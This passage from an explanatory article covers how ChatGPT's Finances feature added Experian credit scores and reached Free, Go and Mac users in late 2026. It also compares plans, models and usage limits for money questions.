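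The Federal Trade Commission can also act against companies that deceive consumers, whether or not they are financial institutions, so OpenAI's published promises have some legal force. If OpenAI kept synced data for months after a user disconnected, without a reason listed in its policy, the commission could treat its 30-day deletion promise as deceptive. In February 2024, the commission warned that a company might also break the law by quietly changing its terms to allow AI training on data it had already collected.

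## Credit scores, then Free and Go users: September to November 2026

OpenAI's next big change to Finances after the June expansion was to add credit scores and credit reports from Experian, which US Plus and Pro subscribers began to get on September 21. Free and Go users in the US started getting Finances on October 2, and the feature came to the Mac app in November.

### Connecting a credit report

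A credit report lists a person's loans and credit cards, what they owe on each, and whether they have paid on time. A credit score is a number calculated from that report, which lenders use to judge how likely the person is to repay. ChatGPT shows VantageScore 3.0, developed by Experian, Equifax and TransUnion, the three main US credit bureaus. It runs from 300 to 850, and higher is better.

To connect a credit report, users ask ChatGPT or select the option on the Finances page, then verify their identity in an Experian form. OpenAI tells them to enter personal details and verification codes in that form, not in the conversation, where they would stay in the chat history. The connection is separate from Plaid, so someone who doesn't want ChatGPT to see their purchases can connect only their credit report.

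Checking a credit score this way is a soft inquiry, which doesn't affect the score. Applying for a loan or credit card usually causes a hard inquiry, which can lower the score by a few points.

The score and report update once a month, so they can lag well behind the bank data. Suppose someone's report shows a $2,000 balance on a card with a $5,000 limit, and they pay off $1,500. If the card is also connected through Plaid, ChatGPT will probably have the new $500 balance within a day or two. The credit report will keep showing 40% utilization until the card issuer reports the payment and the next monthly update arrives. The figure should then fall to 10%. Until then, ChatGPT has two balances for the same card, and the user has to check the dates to see which is newer.

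Users may see only one score when they first connect, because the history grows with each monthly update. Someone who connected on September 21 would have had about three scores by early December, too few to show much of a trend.

ChatGPT can also send an alert when a new inquiry, account or address appears on the report. An account the user never opened may be a sign of identity theft, but ChatGPT can't dispute it or freeze the user's credit, so the user has to contact Experian. The alerts cover only Experian's records, so ChatGPT wouldn't send one if a thief took out a loan and the lender reported it only to TransUnion.

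Finances can misread a card payment when the card itself isn't connected. A credit report may list cards that the user never linked through Plaid, which could help ChatGPT spot the missing one, although OpenAI doesn't say that it uses reports this way. Connecting Experian can also reveal the balance and limit of a card that the user left out for privacy. Credit reports generally don't include interest rates, so the user may still have to look those up before asking which debt to pay first.

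### Why a lender may see a different score

A lender may use a different scoring model, a different bureau or a report from another date. Many US lenders use VantageScore's main competitor, FICO, which weighs the same kind of information differently. Some lenders report to only one or two bureaus, so a car loan could appear on someone's TransUnion report but not on the Experian report that ChatGPT uses.

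OpenAI warns that if the lender's score is lower than the one in ChatGPT, the lender may charge the borrower more interest or turn them down. For example, someone who sees 700 in ChatGPT might plan a house purchase around the rate a lender advertises for that score, then find that the lender's score for them is 670. One of OpenAI's suggested questions is what to understand about credit before applying for a mortgage. A good answer would include advice to ask the lender which score it uses.

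### The opening to Free and Go users

On October 2, Finances began rolling out to US Free and Go users on the web, iOS and Android. Most ChatGPT users don't pay for it, so this was probably the largest of the three expansions by number of eligible people.

According to OpenAI, the feature opened to Plus subscribers on June 25, about 6 weeks after the Pro preview began and about 14 weeks before the Free and Go rollout. Counted from June 30, when Hall reported the expansion, the gaps are about 6.5 weeks and 13.5 weeks.

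OpenAI kept to the order it had announced in May. It hadn't mentioned Go then, and Go subscribers got Finances at the same time as Free users.

OpenAI didn't explain why the second gap was more than twice as long as the first. Caution about sensitive data explains only part of it, since OpenAI had opened Health to all four plans at once in July. Message limits may have been another reason to wait. In August, OpenAI gave free users unlimited text chats with GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheaper model. Before that, a free user correcting a month of transactions could have run out of messages partway through. This is a guess, since OpenAI hasn't linked the two changes.

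There is some evidence that OpenAI considered the trial period over by October. OpenAI's *Napomene o izdanju*, the Croatian version of its product release notes, labels the October 2 entry "GA", usually short for "general availability". OpenAI had not used that term for Finances in its June notices, but the shopping features it released on October 1 have the same label, so the label may be routine.

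Someone who had bought Plus only for Finances now had little reason to keep it. They could switch to the Free plan and still use Finances, though they would start seeing ads. If they had subscribed on June 25, they would have made four payments by October 2, totaling $80.

OpenAI did not say when Free and Go users gained access to credit scores. The September release note limited credit scores to Plus and Pro, and the October 2 note doesn't mention them. But OpenAI's updated help page lists all four plans and does not restrict the Experian connection to particular ones. Free and Go users therefore probably had credit scores by mid-November, and may have had them since they first got the finance feature.

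### What Plus still added

After October 2, people no longer needed Plus to use Finances. The main remaining advantage of Plus for questions about money was probably a stronger model. On October 7, OpenAI began moving ordinary chats on Plus and Pro to GPT-6 Sol. Free and Go users began getting GPT-6 Luna a day later.

| | Free | Go | Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per month | $0 | $8 | $20 |
| Finances | Yes | Yes | Yes |
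| Model in ordinary chat | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Sol |
| More reasoning | Think button | Think button | Choice of levels |
| Tasks triggered by app updates | No | No | Yes |
| Agent that can use signed-in websites | No | No | Yes |

The last two rows affect what users can do after ChatGPT has answered. If Finances finds an unwanted subscription, a Plus subscriber may be able to ask ChatGPT Work to cancel it on the company's website, if the agent can use that site, while a free user has to cancel it themselves. Free users can schedule up to three tasks, each running no more than once a day, which would be enough for a weekly spending check if the tasks can read connected accounts.

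Go adds little to Free for a Finances user. It has higher limits on features such as image generation, but both plans use the same model for ordinary chats and include unlimited text messages.

### Which model answers questions about money

Finances probably follows the same split between Sol and Luna, but OpenAI hasn't confirmed this. The company never announced a replacement for GPT-5.5 Thinking, the default in May, and doesn't name a model on the Finances help page.

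The best evidence for the split is that users can ask about their accounts in any regular conversation, where their plan determines which models are available. According to OpenAI's help page on its models, even the Think button gives Free and Go users GPT-5.6 Luna, not the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol. The page may be out of date about the version, since OpenAI has moved ordinary chats to GPT-6. But OpenAI would have had to make an exception for financial questions to give free users Sol, and it never mentioned one.

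Plus subscribers don't necessarily get the most careful answer either. On September 14, OpenAI stopped ChatGPT switching automatically from Instant, the fastest setting, to a reasoning setting when a question was hard. Typing "think harder" doesn't make it switch. Unless Finances still has its own default, a Plus subscriber who leaves ChatGPT on Instant and asks for a debt plan will get a quick answer. Choosing Medium or High first is sensible for any question that needs several calculations.

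OpenAI has published no finance scores for GPT-6 Sol or GPT-6 Luna. It has published results on its finance benchmark only for two versions of GPT-5.5. Luna is newer than the model Pro subscribers used in May but belongs to a cheaper line, so it could be better or worse at finance tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* describes the GPT-5.6 version of Luna as the fastest and lowest-cost model in its family.

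For broad advice, the difference may be small, since Choukhmane and colleagues got similar main results from three different models. Calculation errors are a bigger concern, particularly for people with little money. Suppose someone has $400 in checking on the last day of the month. They owe $350 in rent on the 1st and $90 for their phone on the 2nd, and their pay arrives on the 3rd. They will be $40 short for a day. A model that only compares the month's income with the month's bills would miss this shortfall, and the bank might charge an overdraft fee.

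People in that position are probably more likely to be on the Free plan than on Pro. They got Finances last and, if it follows the split in models between plans, they also got the weaker model.

The October update also lets both models include interactive tools in their answers, such as calculators and bill splitters. A calculator that shows how a larger monthly payment shortens a loan would be useful in Finances, but OpenAI hasn't said whether these tools can use synced data. The Pro reasoning option, which uses GPT-6 Astra, doesn't support interactive tools.

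### Usage limits

OpenAI hasn't published a usage limit for Finances on any plan. It says free users have unlimited everyday text chats, subject to abuse safeguards, but have separate limits on file uploads, voice, data analysis and other tools.

It is unclear which side of that line a financial question falls on. "What bills are coming up?" looks like an everyday chat, but adding up a year of restaurant spending might count as data analysis, especially if ChatGPT runs code to do it. Free users could then reach a limit on the questions where code makes the arithmetic more reliable. ChatGPT notifies users when they reach a limit.

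### The Mac app and changes through early December

OpenAI announced on X that Finances had come to ChatGPT's Mac app, according to an IT Home report carried by 新浪网. After updating the app, users can open Finances from the sidebar and connect their accounts. Mac users could already do this in a browser, so the release mainly saved them from switching between the app and the browser.

The report dates the announcement to November 12, which is the date in China. It was published at 11:49 a.m. Beijing time, when it was still the evening of November 11 throughout the mainland United States. OpenAI's help page for Finances doesn't confirm the Mac release. It lists only the web, iOS and Android, but that list may predate the release.

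The same report describes several functions that OpenAI doesn't list on that help page, including weekly financial updates, a stock watchlist and custom financial tools. It also says people can use Finances by voice, which fits with OpenAI letting voice conversations use connected apps from September 23. The report doesn't say when the other functions arrived or whether every plan has them.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have changed which plans include Finances between the Mac release and early December. But it has begun bringing GPT-6.2 to ordinary chats, again without publishing a finance score. On December 2, it opened dots, the agents that can monitor a recurring bill, to Plus subscribers but not to Free and Go users.
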